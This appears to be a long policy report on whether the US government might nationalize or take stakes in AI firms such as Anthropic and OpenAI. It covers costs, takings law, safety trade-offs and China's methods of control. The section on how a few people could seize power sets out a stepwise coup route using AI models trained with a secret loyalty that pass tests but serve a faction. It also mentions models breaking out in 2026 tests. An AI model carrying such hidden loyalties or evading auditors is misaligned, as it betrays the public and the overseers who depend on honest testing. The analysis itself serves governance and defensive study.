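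The rival forecast introduced the term "soft nationalization" for AI. It predicted that Washington would gain control gradually as its security worries grew, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. American policymakers believe that private competition keeps the country ahead. Google and Microsoft have also built their AI work into much larger businesses, which makes it hard to take over separately. The forecast listed 13 groups of policy levers, including government liaison officers inside firms, approval of large training runs, customer blacklists, security clearances and shareholdings. It argued that some combination of these would meet the government's security needs in nearly every scenario.

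By early December 2026, the second forecast had proved more accurate. Washington had used or requested several of the listed measures, including early access to models, limits on foreign customers and outside audits. No joint project of the kind Aschenbrenner described is publicly known. The closest is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme launched in late 2025 that gives scientists AI tools and leaves the AI firms as they are. When *TIME* asked President Trump in the autumn about nationalizing the leading AI developers, he flatly said no, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

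But it is too early to call Aschenbrenner wrong, because the period his forecast covers has not begun. The soft nationalization forecast was also easier to satisfy, since it gave no dates and almost any new rule counts as support for it. Even so, its prediction of steadily rising control did not match events very closely. The Commerce Department dropped its June order within three weeks, a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations, and in November officials were discussing how to shield firms from liability.

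The two forecasts disagree mainly about how frightened the government will become. Purchase prices, lawsuits and the risk of slowing the industry are good reasons for an administration with ordinary worries to avoid ownership, but they would matter much less to one that believed superintelligence was a year away.

### What shareholdings have given governments

Governments have long bought stakes in companies to secure strategic supplies. In 1914 the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, which Britain did not produce. Winston Churchill, then the navy minister, persuaded Parliament to pay £2.2 million for 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the ancestor of BP. The company needed capital, and the navy got a long-term contract for fuel. The government appointed two directors with a veto, but the Treasury promised to use it only on matters such as foreign policy and naval contracts, and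 to leave commercial decisions to the company.

That promise mattered almost sixty years later, during the oil shortage of 1973, when Prime Minister Edward Heath asked BP to supply Britain ahead of other countries. The state still held about half of BP's shares, but the company's chairman, Eric Drake, would not break his contracts with foreign customers unless Heath put the order in writing, and Heath did not. The supply contract had been useful to the navy from the start, but the shares gave the government little help in an emergency that no contract covered.

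The American stake in Intel brought even less formal control. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company in August 2025 and took no board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. Most of the money was grants Intel had already won but not yet received. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. But it had put pressure on Intel before the deal. CBS News reports that Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China, and days later announced that Tan had agreed to the stake.

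The deal has done well as an investment. Trump told *TIME* that it had already earned $60 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the holding's peak value at $61 billion but reported in October that it had fallen to roughly $41 billion, which would still be a gain of about $32 billion. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for the way many of the administration's deals are structured is untested.

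The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the U.S. government control but pays no dividend. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed the president's permission to buy U.S. Steel in 2025, and the share was one of the conditions. U.S. Steel now needs consent to move its headquarters or production abroad, change its name, cut promised investment or close certain plants. Its charter names Trump as the person who decides while he is president, and gives that power to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. Within three months, U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would block it.

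A golden share in an AI firm could let the government veto the sale of the company, the export of its model weights or the release of a model. This would serve a government interested in security better than a tenth of the ordinary shares. But officials could demand a golden share from U.S. Steel because a foreign buyer needed their approval. They would not have that leverage over an American AI firm that is not selling itself to foreigners, although they might if the firm wanted loans, land or power-plant permits.

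### The proposals for AI firms

The idea of public shareholdings in AI came partly from the industry. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed that the government create a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). At the start of July, OpenAI was reported to have offered the government a 5% stake (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed anything similar by then, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported.

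Trump has stayed interested but has not committed himself. Asked in the *TIME* interview about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late November his attention had moved to Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) relays a report that White House officials took the idea of a stake in Nvidia seriously, although Trump had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid.

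Trump worried that somebody might sue the government for insider trading. The problem would be worse with a publicly traded AI firm, because officials with early access to an unreleased model know things about the company's prospects that other investors do not, and they also set rules that could affect its share price.

By early December neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a deal. When Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its stock market listing in November, the buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

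Senator Sanders wants far more than 5%. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares instead of cash, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, explains that each company would issue new shares to the Treasury. A firm with 100 shares would have to create another 100, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later issued more shares, the government could tax those too, which would keep its holding at half.

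A seven-member commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions it thought harmful to Americans, and would appoint directors in proportion to the government's holding. With exactly half the votes, it could block almost any decision but would need one more vote to pass one on its own. Companies would also have to spin off their AI businesses, so Google could not keep its AI models inside the company that runs its search engine.

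Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Reason objects that the tax would depress the companies' value. If it halved their share prices, the payment would halve too. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing even if the AI boom collapsed. The Treasury would not lose money on the shares, since it would pay nothing for them, but programmes that had come to depend on the income would lose funding.

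*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under Republicans. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto it, and his interest has been in deals he negotiates himself.

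### What a purchase would cost

Anthropic has had a market price since 19 November, when its shares closed their first day at $97.17. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI is still private. In November it reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after asking for $1.4 trillion, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* recounts. At those valuations, a purchase would cost:

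| Stake | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $88 billion | $63 billion | $150 billion |
| 10% | $175 billion | $125 billion | $300 billion |
| 51% | $893 billion | $638 billion | $1.53 trillion |
| 100% | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3 trillion |

The United States budgeted about $1 trillion for defence in the 2026 fiscal year. Buying a tenth of each firm would cost almost a third of that, and buying a majority of each would cost about a year and a half of defence spending. Buying both firms entirely would cost three years' worth. These figures exclude Google, xAI and Meta. By comparison, Congress authorised $700 billion for the bank rescue in 2008.

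These sums are rough. The Anthropic figure includes shares promised to staff but not yet issued. Existing shares alone were worth about $1.3 trillion at the same price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The larger figure is the better guide to a full purchase, because the buyer would have to honour or pay off the promised shares. Buyers also usually pay more than the market price for control. At a 30% premium, 51% of Anthropic would cost about $1.16 trillion. The new owner would also take over a company that has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing.

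A government that bought 51% of the ordinary shares in Anthropic or OpenAI could still be outvoted on the board. Before its listing, Anthropic had given a trust with no financial interest in the company the power to elect most of its directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Sanders's bill would override these provisions.

### The duty to pay

If the US government seized a company instead of negotiating to buy it, it would still have to pay the owner. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally set compensation at market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. The government can take possession first and leave the owner to sue for the money.

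Compensation covers more than buildings and machines. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the Army owed the owner for customers lost during the takeover, as well as rent for the plant. In 1984 the Court held in a case about the chemical company Monsanto that trade secrets can also be property. If officials copied a firm's model weights, they would probably owe the firm something, but a court would struggle to decide how much, because the firm could still sell the model and its loss would depend on what the government did with the copy.

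Regulation is much cheaper for the government than taking ownership, because it rarely has to compensate a company for a rule that makes it less profitable. To decide whether compensation is owed, courts consider how much value the rule destroyed, what the owners could reasonably have expected when they invested, and what kind of interference it was. Owners usually lose unless the rule destroys almost all of the property's value.

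A government that wants to buy a stake in an AI firm could pay less if investors fear regulation. Suppose investors think there is a 40% chance of a strict licensing law that would halve Anthropic's value. They should value the company at 0.6 × $1.75 trillion + 0.4 × $0.875 trillion, or $1.4 trillion. A 10% stake would cost $140 billion instead of $175 billion, even though Congress had passed nothing. The firm might accept an even lower price if the sale removed the threat of the law.

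The law sets some limits on how the government can acquire a firm's property. When a court values seized property, it ignores any fall in price caused by the planned seizure. The Supreme Court has also stopped officials from demanding property in exchange for a permit when the demand is unrelated to the permit's purpose, though those cases concerned land. Neither rule helps a firm that agrees to sell, because it would have to sue the same officials whose goodwill it sold to gain.

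The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill instead calls the levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", and governments do not owe compensation for taxes. The label also helps with the constitutional rule that some taxes on property must be divided among the states by population. The companies would argue that taking half of their shares is confiscation, even if the bill calls it a tax. The Supreme Court has said that a tax could be arbitrary enough to count as a taking, but it has almost never found one that was, and it has not considered a federal tax like this one.

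### What a seizure would miss

A government that paid full price for an AI firm would still get less than the price suggested, because much of what the firm's researchers know about training models has never been written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years' experience on the technical side of a frontier firm, compares such firms to sports teams as much as to steel mills. There is no settled recipe for a leading model, so researchers choose settings partly by guesswork, and they sometimes cannot say why one training run succeeded and another failed. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in jhallard's judgement it still had not caught up with the leaders in early 2026.

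Researchers can also leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would make it very hard to order them to stay. Many no longer need the salary. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites the research firm Sacra's estimate that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested shares. A compulsory purchase at a fair price would turn those shares into cash and remove one reason to stay.

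jhallard estimates that a seized model would also be outdated within a quarter. Producing its successors depends on customers as well as staff, because customers supply training data by using the product and their payments help the firm raise money for chips. jhallard imagines the government forcing a firm to retrain its model for military use. Senior staff resign, investors start to fear political interference, and money runs short. The government then rescues the firm in return for board seats, but the firm it now controls is no longer at the frontier.

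The story is invented, and its middle part does not match Anthropic's experience in 2026. Despite the Pentagon's ban and the June order, the company's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and in November it completed the largest stock market listing on record. Political pressure alone evidently did not frighten investors away. A takeover might, because they would actually lose the company.

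How staff would behave is just as uncertain. AT&T's managers kept running the telephone network for the Post Office in 1918, and leading physicists chose to work on the Manhattan Project. Some AI researchers might welcome state control if they feared the commercial race. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios column, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their firms' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If models take over more of the research, a firm's know-how will depend less on its staff and more on its model weights, so a seizure will capture more of it.

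### What might trigger full nationalization

War is the reason for taking over AI firms with the most historical support, since the United States took over radio, telephones and steel during wars. But the United States was also at war with Iran in early 2026, when it had its worst dispute with an AI firm, and it responded by excluding the firm. A conflict over Taiwan would create more pressure for a takeover because it could cut off the supply of new chips, and the government would then have to decide who used the existing ones. It might start with the Defense Production Act, which does not require it to own the firms.

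Analysts often suggest that a disaster caused by AI could also trigger a government takeover. The United States had a partial test of this in November, when failures hit airlines, email and banks within days of each other and many people suspected AI. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that federal officials called the failures separate technical faults, which some members of Congress doubted. Trump responded publicly, "It's life". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published a plan for stricter disclosure and better audits that also considered a switch to shut down rogue models. Neither proposed a takeover. This is only weak evidence of how governments would respond to a real catastrophe, since nobody has shown that AI caused the outages and they did not kill large numbers of people.

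Aschenbrenner expects state control to follow a leap in capability that convinces officials superintelligence is close. The firms' leaders came close to saying that it is on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits that day. Amodei suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. Anthropic also disclosed that day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it bears directly on the work of intelligence agencies. Cryptographers formed an emergency review group,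 and no official is known to have suggested taking over Anthropic.

Voters might demand public ownership for economic reasons. Sanders's bill is the clearest sign of such demand, and the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Opposition to data centres may have helped the Democrats win the midterm elections. So far, though, this pressure has led to more proposals to tax or share the firms' wealth than to run the firms.

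Financial collapse is the trigger for government ownership with the best peacetime precedents in the United States. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion emergency loan. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later dismissed the claim. In 2009 the Treasury received about 61% of General Motors in its bankruptcy, and it finished selling those shares in 2013 at a total loss of more than $10 billion. A collapse removes the main obstacles to government ownership because the price falls to almost nothing and the owners ask the government to step in.

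Neither leading AI firm is close to that point, although both need a great deal of outside money. OpenAI reportedly raised $15 billion in November, half of what it first sought, and it is still spending more than it earns. Anthropic is also losing money, but it raised about $107 billion through its listing and the private sale. If investors stopped paying for growth, Anthropic's computing commitments would become a problem for Amazon and Google as well, which would give the government a reason to rescue Anthropic. Both earlier rescues ended with the government selling its shares.

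## Is AI safer in the hands of the state or of private firms?

A war or a financial crash might explain why a government took over an AI firm, but whether the takeover was wise depends partly on which danger one fears most. A spy might steal a model, its developers might lose control of it, a few shareholders might keep most of the wealth it creates, or the people in charge of it might use it to dominate everyone else. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. For example, keeping a model at a single guarded government site might give the best protection against theft while also making a coup easiest to plan.

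### Executives whom nobody elected

The people who run AI firms make decisions that could affect everyone, but voters cannot remove them. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asks who will "own and control" the future that AI creates. When he introduced his bill for half-public ownership, he objected to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the matter "with no democratic input", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He also argues that the firms built AI from the public's "collective intelligence", according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict their products will wreck people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization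 unfair. These last two arguments are about who deserves the money and give no reason to think that officials would run the firms more safely.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the state should take the AI firms without paying their owners, and calls this a "sovereignty question". His best point is that outsiders cannot tell whether forecasts of catastrophe from people inside the firms are sincere or a way of advertising how powerful the product is. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, for example, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On a matter this serious, it is reasonable to want someone who answers to the public to be able to inspect the firms.

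But inspectors can examine a firm that the state does not own. Ackerman's legal plan is also weak because it relies on the Defense Production Act, which no longer lets the government requisition property. The government would also still have to compensate the owners.

Voters would have only indirect control under public ownership too, because political appointees would run the firms and voters could remove them only by changing the president. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress and the press to supervise these officials as well. That would make them more accountable than a chief executive, at least in principle, but such oversight works badly for secret programmes. For example, the government collected Americans' telegrams for thirty years before a Senate committee found out.

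### What to do with a failed firm

Ackerman thinks AI is a weapon of mass destruction, while the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think it may turn out to be a poor business. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, they point out that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. The leading models are much alike, which keeps prices down, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies instead of letting them disappear.

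They would split each firm in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development. Its data centres would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges, like a public water or electricity company. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would move to civil service pay. The laboratories would make their models open, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

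Anthropic's November listing showed that investors have not yet reached that conclusion. Schneier and Sanders say the firms are worth saving for their talented staff, but a large pay cut would drive many of them to any private competitor still in business. The plan therefore works best if the whole industry fails at once. One commenter on the essay objected that if the firms failed, somebody would buy their assets. Others did not trust the current government to use the laboratories for the public good.

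Openness also complicates the wider case for public control. Schneier and Sanders want to publish what the public laboratories make, while people who favour state control for security reasons want to keep it secret. A government could not do both with the same model, so people who support "public control" in general may seriously disagree about what the public would get.

### Guarding the weights

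Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government has decades of experience protecting dangerous things, such as nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets, and is generally good at it. They would prefer that public employees in a closed, classified building be the first to encounter a superintelligent system, rather than engineers whose employer wants to sell it.

The government has a better record of protecting nuclear weapons and material than digital secrets. Guards can count warheads and weigh plutonium, but digital secrets are easy to copy, and the government has lost some important ones, including the NSA files that Snowden leaked. Model weights are more like those files than like plutonium because they are also easy to copy.

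*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if the United States and its allies merged all their leading AI work into one project. The merged project would have more money for security and fewer separate systems for an attacker to break into. But it would also have many buildings and employees, and a thief would need to enter only one building or bribe one employee. It would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the model's weights would be harder to steal but that more capable attackers would try. A merger might therefore protect a model from criminals and smaller states but not from China.

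They also doubt that the government has to own or merge the firms to protect them. It could provide the security itself, or set a high standard and make the firms pay to meet it. The firms would have a strong reason to comply, because otherwise they would have to give up a very profitable business.

### Ending the race

Firms that fear losing to a competitor may rush and neglect safety, and each additional developer raises the chance that somebody will build a system nobody can control. A single public project would end the race between American firms, though teams inside it might still race each other. Competition also helps safety by giving firms a reason to expose faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could remove much of the harmful racing while preserving useful competition, though they admit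 that good regulation is difficult.

The effect of a merger on America's lead over China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down at a dangerous moment without losing it, so a merger that sped up American work might make it easier to be careful later. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and pooling all their chips gains them another three. They would then have up to nine months to work on safety before China caught up. But if Beijing responds by merging its own projects and gains four months, the lead falls to five months, which is shorter than it was before the American merger.

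The real numbers are unknown, and other things could shrink the lead. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply, or try harder to steal the project's work. Even with a long lead, a government that set up the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

### Innovation and political favour

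Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that competing firms find out by trying them while customers abandon the failures. Under government ownership, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He applies this argument to both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing deals). He would address AI's problems with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

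Sitaraman and Pascal reply that the US government has often been a source of new technology, and that private firms neglect work that earns little. Companies have spent billions of dollars choosing which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less improving veterans' benefits. Both sides can be right, because inventing something to meet a public need is a different task from improving a product that millions of customers use in different ways.

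Thierer's argument is too broad when applied to shareholdings. A government that held a 5% non-voting stake in a firm would not have to choose a technical approach. A better reason for concern is that it might favour the firm over its competitors to protect its investment.

Slower innovation is an advantage to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, but slowing only American developers adds little safety if foreign developers keep going.

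Evidence of the danger of political abuse has grown since Thierer wrote in June. In August, Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. Private ownership did not prevent this, but it let Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms in public and then sue. A firm whose directors owed their jobs to the defence secretary probably would not have done either.

### How a few people could seize power

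Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would have no rivals. Rival developers have the skill to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also sell advanced AI to the public, which gives ordinary people and institutions some of the same power. A project without competitors could keep its best models to itself. It would also work more closely with the president, who has time to deal with only a limited number of firms.

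In the worst case a small group could use such a project to take over the government. Hadshar and Davidson describe several of the conditions for this, and Dwarkesh Patel's warning about obedient AI supplies another. Together they suggest the following route:

1. Today a coup needs the help of many people. Soldiers have to use force, and officials have to carry out orders. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails.
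2. AI systems take over much of this work, so leaders need fewer people to cooperate.
3. A small group gains control over whom the systems obey. It might do so openly, by making them follow one leader's orders without exception. It might instead train them to have a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests and serve the group when it matters.
4. The group keeps the strongest models for itself and uses them to plan, to break into opponents' computers and to find out who might resist. No competitor sells anything as good to its opponents.
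5. Outsiders notice too late, because most of the experts who could find a secret loyalty work for the project, and legislators depend on it for information.
6. The group takes power. Its AI systems do not desert or change their minds, so it may be able to stay there permanently.

No government has AI that could replace an army, and current models are not obedient enough for a plotter to rely on, as the test breakouts of 2026 showed. But research that makes AI do what its operators want would also make it reliable for plotters, unless something limits which orders the AI will follow.

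A chief executive has no soldiers, but could take much the same route by putting a secret loyalty into a model and selling it to the military, so that the government supplies the weapons. Executives can also use their firms' most capable models first, and may keep some unreleased for months. Police, courts and rival firms constrain them. Officials command armed forces and can classify information, but they may know little about how a model was trained. The worst combination might be a president and a chief executive acting together, since they would have both state power and control over the model's training.

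Under private or public ownership, the danger grows as fewer people control the AI and as it becomes harder for others to see what they are doing. Private ownership is therefore not much of a safeguard if one firm has a long lead, nor is public ownership if a few officials control the project in secret.

### Safeguards for both

Splitting decisions among several bodies would make a plot harder. One could train a model, another could test it, and a third could decide on its military uses, with no single person able to change the model's instructions. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a version of this in which a merged project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would then have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. For private firms, they suggest a central body that must approve the training of any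 much more capable model. They warn that a single project's rules would be easier to abandon than real competition, because its leaders could change the rules themselves but could not remove a rival.

Congress could decide which domestic uses of AI are lawful and who may order them, so that an administration could not give itself new powers by memo. Courts can enforce such limits, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But legislators can also grant too much power in an emergency, as they did in 1918 when they authorized the president to take over the telephone system. An expiry date would at least force them to reconsider the powers they had granted.

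Outside auditors would need the training data and a record of who changed what, as well as the finished model, because a secret loyalty might appear only in circumstances that no test reproduces. They would also need the power to stop a release, which the White House accord does not give them. Auditors of a government project would need the same access but might have more trouble getting it, because officials can refuse on grounds of secrecy.

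The last safeguard is a model that refuses unlawful orders, as a soldier should. It would have to refuse its developer's chief executive as well as the president. Such a model is difficult to design, because lawyers often disagree about what is lawful and a mistaken refusal in battle could get people killed. A more practical start would be a few clear cases, such as an order to use force against Congress or to hide a change in the model from its auditors. Refusal would not prevent abuses that are legal, and whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusals, so this safeguard depends on divided control and good audits.

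American law currently discourages the use of trained refusals as a safeguard, because the D.C. Circuit's September ruling lets the Pentagon treat them as a supply chain risk. Congress could solve this by requiring the same few refusals from every supplier, which would also answer the complaint that a private company chose them.

### Public AI alongside private firms

Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government build its own AI and leave the private firms in business. The government would own data centres, train models for public purposes and hire the engineers to do it. When they wrote in 2024, existing programmes fell well short of this. A scheme that gave researchers computing power relied on companies to donate much of it, and a private contractor had built the Pentagon's shared AI platform. The Energy Department wanted $455 million for its own programme, about 0.05% of what Anthropic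 has since committed to spend on computing over several years.

A public developer could be useful without matching frontier models. It could do work that private firms refused to do or overcharged for, and its staff could judge whether a contractor's claims were true. If the Pentagon had owned a good enough model in February 2026, it would have had less reason to threaten Anthropic. Sitaraman and Pascal also cite Elon Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use Starlink for an attack as an example of what can happen when a government depends on one supplier.

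They would regulate the private firms as the United States has regulated utilities. The law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway could have charged competing mines more. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from also developing models. A second rule would make chip makers, cloud companies and model developers serve all customers on equal terms, and a third would limit foreign ownership. It is unclear how the equal-terms rule would have affected Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company could perhaps have kept its two limits if it had applied them to every customer.

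Sitaraman and Pascal dispute the claim that only large, lightly regulated companies can keep the United States ahead of China. They say that AT&T's famous research arm, Bell Labs, did its work while regulators controlled AT&T's prices. They also doubt that companies with business in China will always put American interests first.

This third position deals well with dependence on suppliers and keeps several developers in competition. It does less about obedient AI, because a model the government built for itself would have no outside supplier to object to its use. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. These safeguards would have to be in place before the model is, since an agency that already relied on it would resist new limits.

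Several governments could also build advanced AI together, so that no single president controlled it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, but Forethought presents most of the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue.

### What the disagreement turns on

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging Western AI development would do more harm than good, because of the concentration of power. They are very unsure, and say that anybody confident that a merger would be good should not be. Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has yet established:

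- Could the government protect several firms as well as it could protect one project? If it could, the security argument for a merger mostly disappears.
- Would China speed up in response to a merger, and does it have enough chips to do so?
- Can regulation stop private firms from racing at the expense of safety? The accord's first deadlines, in December and January, will be a small test.
- Can auditors reliably find a secret loyalty in a model? If they cannot, it is dangerous to give any one developer's model a large role in the armed forces, whoever owns the developer.
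- How long can one group keep the best AI to itself? A lead of three to seven months over open-weight models leaves plotters little time, but AI that improves itself could lengthen it.
- Is it more likely that developers will lose control of AI or that somebody will use it to seize power? Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept their whole account of the danger of coups and still prefer a single project.

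## How do China and other states handle AI firms?

There is no public record of a Chinese AI firm openly refusing its government's terms or suing over them, as Anthropic did in the United States. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and its officials have so many ways to influence a company that they seldom need to give it a formal order. Most other governments have a different problem, which is that the best models available to them belong to firms in the United States or China.

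### How China steers firms it does not own

The most formal method is mandatory registration. Since August 2023, a company has had to register a chatbot or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public in mainland China. The company first tests the model against an official standard. It must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on subjects such as undermining the state, and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, so a firm can't pass by making it refuse everything political. Officials then run their own tests. The rules exempt models used only for research or internal work, so under them Beijing can block a model's public release in mainland China but not its training.

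The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu as racing to build powerful systems under these constraints, though the industry has worried more about getting enough chips than about the rules. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) argues that people in other countries who adopt Chinese models also adopt the party's information controls.

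The Chinese Communist Party has organisations inside private companies. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in China's Private Sector* reports that about 73% of private companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (TikTok's parent company), had one by 2024, up from less than 30% a decade earlier. That growth is doubtful, because the party's own statistics gave the same 73% for the end of 2017. Some of these organisations do little more than run study sessions, so having one shows little about who makes a company's decisions.

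The Chinese government can gain power over a company through a "golden share", usually a stake of about 1%. investingLive's *China is taking small stakes in tech firms to tighten control* (2023) reports that the government-backed funds that buy these stakes get a board seat, a veto over important decisions, or both. Sayari (2026), a data company, traces the practice to the media business, where it let companies raise private and foreign money while the government kept some influence. Oster and Osawa, writing for The Information, linked the state's stake in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary to an effort to oversee news and social media. Stanford Law School's *China Puts Elites on Notice as Critical Party Congress Begins* quotes the corporate governance scholar Curtis Milhaupt, who thinks this "ideological component" distinguishes China from other economies with many state companies. A director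 whom officials appoint to oversee content may have no say in how the company trains a model.

AI firms also rely partly on the state for computing power and customers. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, state-owned companies are building large computing centres, and the planning ministry approves AI data centres and tracks the country's total compute. The latest five-year plan calls for public purchasing and leasing of computing services, and for national monitoring of capacity. In late 2025 Alibaba could not install AI servers fast enough to meet its orders, and Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* attributes much of that demand to public bodies and state-linked companies. Firms that rely on such customers have reason to anticipate what officials want.

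Chinese officials also put pressure on AI firms without publishing a rule. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* recounts that officials reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit the United States. Six months later, the internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip, though no published Chinese rule banned them from buying it. If the reports are right, the companies gave up computing power they wanted in order to help Chinese chipmakers.

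### The campaign against technology companies

In 2020 and 2021 the Chinese government punished and restricted private companies without taking them over. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later officials halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York despite regulators' misgivings. Within days regulators had its app removed from Chinese app stores, and they later fined it about $1.2 billion. The government also limited children to three hours of online games a week and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects.

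The companies obeyed. Alibaba dropped its exclusive contracts, Didi left the New York exchange, and Ma gave up control of Ant. Tencent and Alibaba each promised 100 billion yuan for social causes that President Xi Jinping favoured.

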